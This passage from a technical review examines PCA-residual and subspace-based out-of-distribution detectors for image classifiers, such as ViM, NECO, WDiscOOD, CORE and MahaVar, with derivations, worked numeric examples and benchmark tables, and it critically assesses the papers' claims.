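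ActSub still needs training images for its cosine similarities. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also applies SVD to the head's weights, but its detector, ClaFR, builds the subspace without training data. This is useful when someone has released a model without its training images.

### Variance around the overall mean or around the class means

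The usual score for a PCA residual is its length, ‖(I − UUᵀ)(x − μ)‖, also called the reconstruction error because it measures what is lost when a feature is rebuilt from its D principal components. ViM uses the same kind of residual with a different origin. *Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) combines the reconstruction error with the energy score, because logits discard information in the feature and a score based only on the feature ignores the class weights. In Zöngür and colleagues' comparison on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the combination had an average AUROC of 88.8% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.2% for energy alone. The largest gain was on Textures, from 86.0% to 92.6%.

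PCA on all the features mixes two sources of variance. The overall covariance matrix is the sum of the within-class covariance, which describes how images differ from their class mean, and the covariance of the class means themselves. A direction can therefore rank high only because the class means differ along it, as e₁ does in the example. The within-class covariance leaves this contribution out:

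S_w = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ_c(i))(xᵢ − μ_c(i))ᵀ

Here n is the number of training images and μ_c(i) is the mean feature of image i's class. If the columns of U are now the leading eigenvectors of S_w, the residual of a new feature x relative to class c is (I − UUᵀ)(x − μ_c). The residual's squared length is called its energy, which is unrelated to the energy score. The classes share U but have different means, so a detector must also select a class for each new input.

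*Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (Gul, Elmahallawy et al., 2026) bases a detector on this construction. The detector computes a residual score in the part of a shared within-class PCA basis that other methods would discard. A second score measures how well the class-centred residual aligns with the class's weight vector.

A weight score of this kind would be useless for a residual in the null space, because every null-space direction is perpendicular to every class weight. A within-class residual, however, can contain directions that the head uses. In the three-dimensional example, the residual of (0, 0, 0) relative to the class mean near (3, 0, 0) is about (−3, 0, 0), which points opposite to that class's weight. Its length shows that the input is unusual, and its direction shows that the input has too little of the property that defines the class.

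Gul and colleagues report consistent improvements in AUROC and FPR95 over strong baselines, on both convolutional networks and transformers. They argue that most PCA detectors concentrate on high-variance directions and miss the signal in the others, which is too sweeping because ViM and the partial distances of Kamoi and Kobayashi already used the low-variance directions. The new element in Gul and colleagues' detector is the combination of a class-centred residual with the class weights.

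### Removing what separates the classes

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, define the residual by what it contributes to telling classes apart. They first whiten the features with the within-class covariance, so that images of the same class vary equally in every direction. They then apply linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions w that maximise

J(w) = (wᵀS_b w) / (wᵀS_w w)

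The matrix S_b measures the spread of the class means, so J is large along directions in which the classes lie far apart relative to their width. The directions with the largest J, called discriminants, span the discriminative subspace. The residual subspace consists of everything perpendicular to them.

WDiscOOD adds two distances. The first is the distance to the nearest class mean in the discriminative subspace, where each class forms its own cluster. The second is the distance to the mean of all the training data in the residual subspace, where the classes overlap, multiplied by a constant α. For a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues keep 1,000 discriminants out of 2,048 dimensions and set α to 5. For a ViT-B/16, they keep 500 out of 768 and set α to 1.

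WDiscOOD's score is closely related to the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, which after within-class whitening is the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean. The means of 1,000 classes differ along at most 999 dimensions, so the ResNet-50's 1,000 discriminants can account for all the differences between them, and every class mean coincides with the overall mean in the residual subspace. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the discriminative and residual subspaces, the Mahalanobis distance is √(d₁² + d₂²), while WDiscOOD uses d₁ + 5d₂. For the ResNet-50, WDiscOOD is therefore essentially a Mahalanobis distance with more weight on the residual. The equivalence isn't exact for the ViT, because its 500 discriminants leave some differences between the classes in the residual.

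The results fit this close relationship. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues report these averages over six OOD datasets with ImageNet-1K as the ID data:

| Detector | ResNet-50 AUROC (%) | ResNet-50 FPR95 (%) | ViT-B/16 AUROC (%) | ViT-B/16 FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDiscOOD | 87.2 | 49.9 | 94.4 | 26.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.6 | 53.2 | 94.3 | 27.2 |
| ViM | 84.9 | 53.7 | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Energy | 49.8 | 96.3 | 94.1 | 27.6 |

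On the ViT, all four detectors are nearly equal. On the ResNet-50, the extra weight on the residual gives a small improvement over the Mahalanobis distance, but that network is unusual because the energy score does no better than guessing on it. On the ResNet-50 that Zöngür and colleagues tested, with a partly different set of OOD data, the energy score had an average AUROC of 86.2% and the Mahalanobis distance only 55.5%. The ranking of detectors can reverse between two networks with the same architecture, so the ResNet-50 result is weak evidence about WDiscOOD in general.

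Because WDiscOOD works without a classification head, Chen and colleagues could also test it on encoders trained by contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together in feature space and pushes others apart. They used a supervised contrastive model, which matches images of the same class, and the image encoder from CLIP, which matches images with their captions. Both had a ResNet-50 backbone. They report that WDiscOOD outperformed other feature-based detectors on both encoders. They also found the residual subspace alone more effective than other subspace methods, and than some detectors that use the classification head. WDiscOOD still needs class labels for the ID images to compute the discriminants.

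### Removing only the predicted class's weight

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, remove just one direction. If w is the weight vector of the class that the network predicts for a feature z, they split the feature into

z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The parallel part z∥ determines the logit of the predicted class, apart from the constant b. The residual z⊥ doesn't affect that logit but can affect the others, so Yang and colleagues' description of z⊥ as everything the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class's logit. Suppose the weight for "cat" is (1, 0) and the weight for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8). The features (2, 0) and (2, 0.9) both have a cat logit of 2 and the same parallel part. Their dog logits are 1.2 and 1.92, so the probability of "cat" falls from 69% to 52%. The residual in CORE is therefore much larger than the null space and still contains a good deal of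 class information. The paper further blurs this distinction by describing ViM, which uses principal components, as a projection onto the head's null space.

CORE uses the direction of the residual and ignores its length. For each class, it averages the residuals of some training images and scales the average to length one. A new feature's membership score is the cosine similarity between its residual and the average direction for the predicted class. Yang and colleagues standardise this score and the energy score on ID data, then add them. They attribute the direction that residuals in a class share to incomplete neural collapse, which leaves some class-specific structure outside the weight direction.

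The alignment gap is the difference between the average cosine similarity of ID images and that of OOD images. It is between 0.048 and 0.086 for three convolutional networks and much larger for two transformers. The table compares the gap with detection results for the three ImageNet models, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

| Network | Alignment gap | Membership alone, AUROC (%) | Energy alone, AUROC (%) | CORE, AUROC (%) |
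|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.086 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.267 | 82.3 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.325 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 90.7 |

A larger gap does not necessarily mean better detection. The gap is three times as large in the ViT as in the ResNet-50, but the membership score has a slightly lower AUROC in the ViT. The gap compares only averages, whereas the AUROC also depends on how much the similarities vary from image to image.

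Over five combinations of network and ID data, including two with CIFAR-100, CORE averaged an AUROC of 84.9%. The best competitor, a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one, averaged 83.6%, and ViM averaged 81.6%. For the ImageNet models, all the detectors that needed training images used only about 13 per class. This suits CORE, which estimates only one direction per class, better than methods that search for nearest neighbours. With the full training set, CORE had a similar lead over the Mahalanobis variant on the three ImageNet models, scoring 87.9% against 86.3%.

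The ablations don't include a membership score on the whole feature, so they don't show how much CORE gains from removing the weight direction. Yang and colleagues argue that the energy and membership scores fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature. But the energy score uses every logit, and most logits also depend on the residual. The correlation between the two scores on ID images ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 across networks.

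The residual direction was also less helpful when the new classes closely resembled the known ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data, CORE had an AUROC of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for the energy score alone. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, CORE did worse than energy on SSB-Hard (67.6% against 70.3%) but better on NINCO (82.5% against 79.5%).

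## Why unfamiliar inputs should show up there

The usual explanation for the low-variance signal is an argument with three premises:

1. Training concentrates the variance of familiar features in a few directions. Researchers have measured this in many classifiers, and part of it follows from simple algebra.
2. Nothing in training forces unfamiliar inputs to be small in the other directions. This is true of the training loss, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs have components there. That is an assumption, and the measurements support it only for some networks and datasets.
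3. A modest component in a low-variance direction is large relative to the variation among familiar inputs. For a single direction this is just arithmetic. Whether it is enough for detection depends on how many directions are involved.

### Familiar features gather in a few directions

Neural collapse is the extreme case of this concentration. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in classifiers trained past the point of zero error on the training images. The features of each class converge on their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, forming a simplex. The head's weight vectors line up with these centred means, and the classifier increasingly assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

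With three classes, the centred means form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane no matter how many dimensions the features have. The same reasoning works for C classes. If the classes are equally large, the centred means add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most C − 1 dimensions. The between-class covariance is

S_b = (1/C) Σ_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

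Every term of this sum is zero in any direction perpendicular to all the centred means, so the rank of S_b is at most C − 1. The total covariance is S_b plus the within-class covariance S_w. If collapse were complete, S_w would be zero and all the variance would lie in at most C − 1 directions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features, so all the variance would lie in nine directions, leaving none in the other 503.

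Under complete collapse, the head's weights would also span the same C − 1 dimensions as the centred class means, so the head's null space and the PCA residual for D = C − 1 would be the same subspace.

The limit on the rank of S_b is proved, but how far S_w shrinks in a real network has to be measured. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard measure, the trace of S_w S_b⁺ divided by C, where S_b⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S_b. The pseudoinverse inverts S_b within the span of the centred class means and is zero outside it, so the measure ignores within-class variance outside that span, which is the part of the features a residual detector uses. A value near zero shows that the classes are narrow within that span compared with the gaps between them, but familiar images can still have large residuals.

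The variance of each principal component is more direct evidence. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, the first nine components held about 70% of the variance, an average of 7.8% each. The other 503 averaged 0.06% each, about 130 times less, but together they still held 30% of the variance, so collapse was far from complete.

### When there are more classes than dimensions

The rank argument does not guarantee that ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K has any direction without variance, even if within-class collapse is complete. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that a simplex of 1,000 class means needs 999 dimensions, and this network has only 768. The class means can therefore span the whole feature space. The variance can still be very uneven across directions. For example, the class means may differ much more along a direction that separates animals from objects than along one that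 separates two kinds of spoon.

Kim and Yoon's detector, MahaVar, starts from the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one. It adds a term for how much an input's distances to the different class means vary. A familiar image should be close to one mean and about equally far from all the others, which gives a high variance. For ordinary squared distances, centred features of length one and a perfect simplex of class means of length R, they show that this variance equals

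4R²ρ / (C − 1)

where ρ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. The rest, 1 − ρ, is the residual's share. In this ideal case, the variance term is therefore another way to measure the residual.

The table gives their average AUROC (%) over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The third column is the number of dimensions left if the class means span as many as possible.

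| Network | Feature dimensions | Dimensions left over | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length-one features | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,049 | 66.5 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 25 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 0 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.2 |

The variance term adds 1.2 percentage points on the ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on the ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to the ViT-B's missing dimensions, and suggest using the term mainly when a network has at least about as many features as classes. Three networks of different designs are weak evidence for this rule. Swin-B gains as much as the ResNet-50, even though it has only 25 spare dimensions and the ResNet-50 has 1,049.

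The plain Mahalanobis distance reaches 87.1% on the ViT-B, while the energy score reaches 72.4%. Unfamiliar inputs can still be detected from the features of a network that cannot form the full simplex, so the explanation requires uneven variance but not complete neural collapse.

### What training leaves open

The loss is computed only on training images, so it neither penalises nor rewards a component that an unfamiliar image has outside the principal subspace. If the backbone ended in a linear layer whose outputs filled only nine dimensions, the features of every image, familiar or not, would lie in those nine dimensions, and no residual could appear.

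Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) prove general results in *GradPCA* about when detection by PCA can work. Let h(x) be the feature of input x, and let S be the second-moment matrix, the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the ID distribution. S is like a covariance matrix, but without subtracting the mean. If h is continuous at x and h(x) has any component outside the range of S, then x must be OOD.

If a direction z lies outside the range and zᵀSz = 0, then ID features have no component along z, because zᵀSz is the average of their squared component in that direction. If the features of an input x do have a component along z, then by continuity so do the features of all inputs sufficiently close to x. ID inputs therefore never occur near x.

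The guarantee holds in only one direction, because an input with no outside component may be either ID or OOD. Seleznova and colleagues also prove a necessary condition, which is that the rank of S must be smaller than the dimension of the space spanned by the features of all possible inputs. The nine-dimensional backbone fails this condition if the features of ID images span all nine dimensions.

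In practice, one has to estimate S from data. Suppose the true matrix has rank C and smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ_C, and the estimate differs from it by at most ε in any direction. An input is then certainly OOD if the share of its squared length inside the top C estimated directions is below

1 − 2ε / (λ_C − ε)

With λ_C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.78. Once ε reaches a third of λ_C, the threshold drops to zero and the theorem can no longer certify any input as OOD.

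Real ID features usually vary at least a little in every direction the network can produce, so these guarantees describe an ideal case. They also don't predict where the features of unfamiliar inputs will lie. Seleznova and colleagues say it is unclear whether OOD features consistently leave the ID subspace, and they note that an attacker can craft inputs that imitate familiar features. Their detector applies PCA to the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. They expect the familiar subspace to be harder to imitate in gradients because gradients have far more dimensions than features.

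### The orthogonality hypothesis

Ben Ammar and colleagues make a more specific claim about where unfamiliar inputs go. As training continues, they propose, the mean of the OOD features becomes perpendicular to the mean of every ID class:

μ_cᵀμ_OOD / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0 for every class c

Their detector, NECO, scores an input by the fraction of its feature's length that lies in the principal subspace:

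NECO(x) = ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖

where the rows of P are the D leading principal components. A feature with a principal part of length 4 and a residual of length 3 has a total length of 5 and scores 0.8. A longer residual relative to the whole feature lowers the score.

They state a theorem that, under neural collapse and exact orthogonality, the OOD mean scores zero while ID inputs do not. The proof uses a lemma that perpendicular vectors remain perpendicular after projection onto the principal subspace. The lemma is false, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but both become (1, 0) when projected onto the first axis. The proof mistakenly treats the projection matrix as the identity, which is correct only when PCA drops no dimensions.

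The claim about the OOD mean can be proved without the lemma. After complete collapse, the leading C − 1 principal components span the same space as the centred class means, which are combinations of the class means. If the OOD mean is perpendicular to every class mean, it is also perpendicular to this whole space, so its projection is zero. The theorem therefore mostly restates its assumption of orthogonality, and the main question is whether that orthogonality occurs.

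Ben Ammar and colleagues tested whether the OOD mean becomes nearly orthogonal to the class means during training. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, used CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as OOD data, and measured the average absolute cosine between the class means and the OOD mean. The cosine fell to low values during training and was much lower in the ViT than in the ResNet-18. In a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, it started at no more than about 0.2 and decreased only slightly. They attribute the low starting value to earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset.

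A low cosine is also less surprising in a ViT's 768-dimensional feature space, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. A ResNet's features come after a ReLU and cannot be negative, so two mean features are exactly perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Near-orthogonality would therefore be stronger evidence in a ResNet than in a ViT, but the ResNet-18 had the higher cosines.

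### From the average to a single image

Even if the means were exactly orthogonal, we would know little about single images. Suppose the first two of three axes span the principal subspace, and two OOD images have the features (5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, 1). Their mean, (0, 0, 1), has a NECO score of zero, but each image scores 5/√26 ≈ 0.98, so both look familiar.

Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hypothesize that OOD images form their own cluster, at about the same angle to every ID class. When they treated the OOD data as one extra class, the angles between all the class means stayed close to equal, although less so with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. They also found that the classes within an OOD dataset are poorly separated, and took this as a sign that they form one cluster. But neither measurement shows how far individual OOD features lie from their mean, since overlapping classes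 can still be widely spread.

Their scatter plots do show individual images. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, the features of OOD images from several datasets lie near the origin, while the ID classes form separate clusters further out. These plots are better evidence for the hypothesis, but they cover only the first two principal components.

Kim and Yoon found that ID features have, on average, a larger share of their squared length in the span of the class means than OOD features do. This held in all 22 combinations of network and OOD dataset where the network had at least as many features as classes. Yet when they used the variance of the distances alone as a detector, its average AUROC was only 59.9% on the three ImageNet networks. The comparison isn't exact, because the detector uses Mahalanobis distances and the average includes the ViT-B. It still illustrates that two groups can have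 reliably different averages and overlap too much for a detector to tell single images apart.

NECO itself does considerably better, partly because on ImageNet Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit. The table shows each part's average AUROC (%) over five OOD datasets. SwinV2 is a transformer, and DeiT is a ViT trained partly to imitate another network.

| Network | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | NECO with the logit |
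|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 60.1 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 78.9 |

The product outperforms both the ratio and the largest logit on every network, so the ratio contains information that the largest logit lacks. However, the ratio alone is a weak detector on the DeiT. Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that the DeiT's unusual training hinders neural collapse.

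These results are somewhat optimistic, because the number of components D was chosen separately for each OOD test set, using the FPR95 on that same set. The chosen values are also hard to reconcile with complete collapse, which would call for nine components on CIFAR-10. For the ResNet-18, the best D was 130 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 250 with house numbers. For the ViT, the best values were 40 and 100, respectively. Performance changed little once D was large enough, so the exact values matter less than how far they all are above nine. The principal subspace that works best therefore contains much more than the differences between class means.

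### The role of pretraining

Rippel and colleagues argued that a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned many of the features that reveal defects. For the same reason, pretraining should make a classifier's residual more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Seleznova and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy on the ID data, one pretrained on a large general dataset and the other trained only on the task. For CIFAR-100, the pretrained network was a ResNetV2-50 and the other a ResNet-34. These are the average AUROCs (%) over six OOD datasets:

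| Detector | Pretrained | Trained only on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.7 | 83.7 |
| Energy | 85.5 | 84.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 82.1 | 82.1 |

The two detectors that use the features do much better on the pretrained network, while the two that use only the logits perform about the same on both networks. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives an advantage to detectors based on departures from the regular structure of ID features. In one sentence they recommend these detectors for networks without pretraining, but this contradicts their results and is probably a slip. The two networks also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

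### How large a component has to be

Kamoi and Kobayashi's figures show what the third premise requires. If the total ID variance is set to 100, each of the 503 low-variance directions has a variance of about 0.06. A component of length 1 in one of these directions then equals 4.1 standard deviations and adds 17 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

Such a component can still go unnoticed in the sum over all 503 directions, which has a standard deviation of about 32 among ID images if the features are Gaussian. Ten such components would add 168, or more than five standard deviations. An unfamiliar image therefore stands out in the sum only if it is unusual in many low-variance directions or extremely unusual in a few.

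### Feature length and image statistics

One simpler explanation for a large residual is that unfamiliar images just produce longer features. All components would then grow together, and the low-variance directions would have no special role. Scaling every feature to length one would remove such a signal, but in Kim and Yoon's results it raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 66.5% to 87.1% on the ResNet-50 and by about one percentage point on each of the two transformers. Differences in length therefore distorted the score on the ResNet-50 but were not the source of the signal.

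The residual may instead reflect low-level image statistics, such as contrast or repeated patterns, and not unfamiliar content. Some results on the ResNet-50 fit this explanation. ViM, which combines the residual with the logits, had an AUROC of 98.0% on Textures, compared with 88.7% for the energy score, but on SSB-Hard it had 65.1%, compared with 72.4%. The residual seems to help detect close-ups of surfaces but make new classes of ordinary objects harder to detect. On Swin-B and ViT-B, however, ViM beat the energy score on both datasets, by 9 to 19 percentage points.

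Corrupted images of known classes provide a more direct test, because blur and noise change the image statistics but leave the content largely intact. Ben Ammar and colleagues report that, for a ViT-B/16, the length of the PCA residual had an AUROC of 62.8% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, compared with 85.4% on SSB-Hard and 99.4% on iNaturalist. The energy score detected the corrupted images better, with an AUROC of 73.5%. In this network, new content affects the residual much more than poor image quality does, which counts against low-level statistics as the main explanation. The ResNet-50 result on Textures comes without a comparable figure, so image statistics may still matter more in that network.

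### What would count against each premise

On Rippel and colleagues' industrial images, the Mahalanobis distance detected defects far better than the Euclidean distance did, which shows that ID variance differs between directions. If training did not concentrate the variance of familiar features, all directions would have about the same ID variance. The two distances would then rank images almost identically, and it would make no difference which components a detector kept.

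If unfamiliar inputs stayed in the familiar subspace, their residuals would be no longer than those of ID images, and the AUROC of the residual's length would be around 50%, or lower if unfamiliar images had shorter features overall. Ben Ammar and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 fits this pattern when CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, with an AUROC of 46.0%. The AUROC rises to 72.5% when the OOD data are house numbers, so whether the premise holds can depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, even within the same network.

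If unfamiliar inputs had components outside the familiar subspace that were small relative to ID variation, their residuals would be slightly longer on average than those of ID images. The two distributions of residual length would overlap almost completely, so the AUROC would stay close to 50% even after whitening.

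## How ViM combines the residual with the logits

The residual detects some unfamiliar inputs very well and others poorly, so it makes sense to combine it with a score that has different weaknesses. In a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues found that the length of the residual separated texture close-ups from ID images much better than any score based on the logits, but did worse than those scores on photographs of unfamiliar plants. ViM turns the residual into a logit for an additional, virtual class, puts it through the softmax together with the class logits, and uses the virtual class's probability as the OOD score.

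### Computing the residual

ViM first moves the origin of feature space to

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b

where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the transposed weight matrix. Measured from the new origin, a feature is x′ = x − o, and the logits Wᵀx + b become simply Wᵀx′. Each logit is then an inner product with one class's weight vector, and the virtual logit can be a similar quantity, with a whole subspace in place of the single vector.

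The shift removes the bias exactly only if b lies in the range of Wᵀ, meaning some feature vector z satisfies Wᵀz = b. Such a vector always exists if the class weights are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as classes. With more classes than features, there are more equations than unknowns, and the pseudoinverse generally gives only a least-squares approximation. Suppose a network has one feature x and two classes, with weights 1 and −1 and biases 3 and 1. The true logits are x + 3 and −x + 1. The formula gives o = −1, so the shifted logits are x + 1 and −x − 1, both too low by 2.

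ViT-B/16, with 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, is in this position. The error does little harm because ViM can take the class logits directly from the network. The open-source implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim* computes them from the original features and includes the bias, so an inexact shift changes only the point from which the residual is measured.

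ViM next finds the principal subspace. It computes the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the ID features measured from the new origin, and keeps the D with the largest eigenvalues. Unlike ordinary PCA, ViM does not subtract the mean feature first. XᵀX divided by the number of images equals Σ + mmᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix and m is the mean of the shifted features. A direction can therefore have a large eigenvalue just because the features lie far from the origin along it. If the mean lies 5 units out along an axis with a variance of 0.01, the eigenvalue is 25.01, and the axis probably ends up in the principal subspace. Because mmᵀ has rank one, this effect takes up roughly one of the D dimensions.

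The other N − D eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix R. The residual is RRᵀx′, and its length is

‖Rᵀx′‖ = √(x′ᵀRRᵀx′)

Wang and colleagues also tested this length alone as a detector, which they call Residual.

### From the residual to a probability

The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so it is very sensitive to their scale. A residual of length 2 next to a top logit of 10 would receive a probability of about 0.0003, and differences between residuals would count for little beside differences between logits. ViM therefore multiplies the length by a constant,

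α = (mean maximum logit) / (mean residual length)

with both means taken over training images. The virtual logit is l₀ = α‖Rᵀx′‖, and the score is

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σᵢ exp(lᵢ))

Suppose the maximum logit averages 10 and the residual length averages 2, so α = 5. A new image has class logits 11, 1 and 0. If its residual has length 1.8, the virtual logit is 9 and the ViM score is about 0.12. If the length is 3, the virtual logit is 15 and the score is about 0.98. The classifier's own probabilities are the same in both cases.

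An image with a long residual can still get a low score if the network produces a large enough logit for one of the known classes. For example, with a residual of length 3 and class logits of 16, 1 and 0, the score falls to 0.27. ViM can therefore treat an unfamiliar image as familiar.

The score is also not the probability that an image is OOD. An image with an average residual and an average top logit of 10 also has a virtual logit of 10, so it scores about 0.5 if the other logits are small. A cutoff of 0.5 could reject a large share of ID images, so the threshold has to be set on held-out ID data, as with any other detector.

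### The same ranking as a sum

ViM ranks images exactly as a simple sum does. Let S stand for Σᵢ exp(lᵢ). Then

1/ViM(x) − 1 = S / exp(l₀)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log(1/ViM(x) − 1) = l₀ − log S = α‖Rᵀx′‖ − log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

The left-hand side always increases with ViM(x), so it ranks the images in the same order and gives the same AUROC and FPR95. The last term is the energy score, E = −log S. ViM is therefore the scaled residual plus the energy, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes it the same way. In the example, the image with logits 11, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −11, so scaled residuals of 9 and 15 give sums of about −2 and 4.

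One extra unit of residual length raises the score as much as α extra units of energy. The classifier's predictions do not determine α. Adding 10 to every bias would leave all class probabilities unchanged and lower every energy by 10, so a ranking by energy alone would stay the same. But the mean maximum logit would rise from 10 to 20, so if the residuals stayed the same, α would double and the residual would count twice as much. Wang and colleagues give the two sources equal importance because nobody knows in advance what the OOD data will be like.

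The ViM paper motivates the residual by the information lost between the features and the logits. But if the head has no null space, as is probably the case in the ViT-B/16, no information is lost, and one could in principle compute the residual from the logits. In such a network, ViM uses information in the logits that the energy score doesn't use.

### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the ID data and tested on OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Their main networks were BiT (a ResNet variant) and ViT-B/16. They also tested two more convolutional networks, RepVGG and ResNet-50d, and two more transformers, Swin and DeiT. ViT and Swin had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and the other four only on ImageNet-1K. None needed retraining. They estimated the principal subspace from 200,000 random training images.

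They compared ViM with eight other detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance on the final feature. These are the average AUROCs (%) over the four OOD datasets:

| Network | ViM | Mahalanobis | Residual | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 90.91 | 86.62 | 84.14 | 78.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.23 | 96.02 | 92.93 | 94.90 |
| RepVGG | 87.81 | 86.07 | 84.19 | 76.36 |
| ResNet-50d | 89.22 | 88.33 | 87.01 | 71.08 |
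| Swin | 94.11 | 92.16 | 92.88 | 87.77 |
| DeiT | 85.25 | 85.03 | 84.15 | 72.80 |

ViM has the highest average of the nine detectors on every network. The paper's abstract highlights its largest lead, 4.3 percentage points over the next-best detector on BiT. On the other five networks, the lead ranges from 0.2 to 1.7 points. The improvement over energy alone is much larger, at 6 to 18 points on every network except the ViT, where energy was already very good.

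Combining the two scores reliably improves detection. Wang and colleagues report results for 24 pairs of network and OOD dataset, and in 23 of them ViM has a higher AUROC than both Residual and energy. The exception is ResNet-50d on ImageNet-O, where Residual reaches 81.15% and ViM 81.02%. (For DeiT on ImageNet-O, they print 95.30% for ViM, but the printed average of 85.25% implies 75.30%.) Such consistent improvement suggests that the two scores make different mistakes.

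DeiT has 768 features, like the ViT-B/16, so the map from its features to its logits probably has no null space. Adding the residual still raised the average AUROC from 72.8% to 85.3%. The residual can therefore help a great deal even when the logits keep all the information in the features.

ViM does less well on FPR95 with this network. It accepted 70.0% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 66.4% for the maximum softmax probability and 63.9% for ODIN. On BiT, ViM's FPR95 was 41.5%, well below the 53.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 79.7% for energy.

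### Results by dataset

The averages hide large differences between the OOD datasets. KL Matching compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class and uses the smallest divergence as the score. On BiT, the AUROCs (%) were as follows:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 |
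| KL Matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 |
| *Mean residual length* | *5.04* | *8.16* | *4.65* | *5.16* |

Residual alone is excellent on Textures and mediocre on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViM does only moderately well on iNaturalist because the residuals there carry less information, and they note that iNaturalist has the shortest average residual of the four datasets. Across the datasets, the AUROC of Residual rises with the average length. But this nearly restates the result, since the AUROC compares those lengths with the lengths for ID images. It doesn't explain why photographs of unfamiliar plants produce short residuals in BiT.

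The plants themselves cannot be the whole reason, because on the same images Residual has an AUROC of 98.6% with the ViT and 98.9% with Swin, but 85% to 91% with RepVGG, ResNet-50d and DeiT. The two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K do best, which fits the idea that a network must learn suitable features before unfamiliar content can show up in its residual.

Wang and colleagues also argue that iNaturalist requires fine distinctions between classes, which the residual cannot make because it does not measure which class an image resembles. The results for KL Matching, which uses only class probabilities, support this, as do those for MOS, which fine-tunes BiT with the classes sorted into groups. MOS reached 98.2% on iNaturalist but only 82.4% on Textures and 60.6% on ImageNet-O.

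ImageNet-O puts scores based on the logits at a disadvantage by design. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the dataset from images in ImageNet-22K classes outside ImageNet-1K, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. BiT is also a ResNet, so it probably makes many of the same confident mistakes. The selection did not use the residual. ViM's 20-point advantage over energy on this dataset is therefore good evidence that the residual can catch confident errors, but the advantage is likely to be smaller on images that were not selected this way.

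The energy score does far better on ImageNet-O with the ViT, at 90.5%. However, the ViT's pretraining data include the larger set of classes from which ImageNet-O was built, so the network may have learned to recognise many of the objects that are meant to be unfamiliar.

ViM's near-perfect result on Textures with BiT probably comes partly from rejecting images because they look like close-ups. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a known object in about 20% of the images, but ViM accepted only 4.7% of all the images, so it must have rejected at least about three-quarters of those with a known object.

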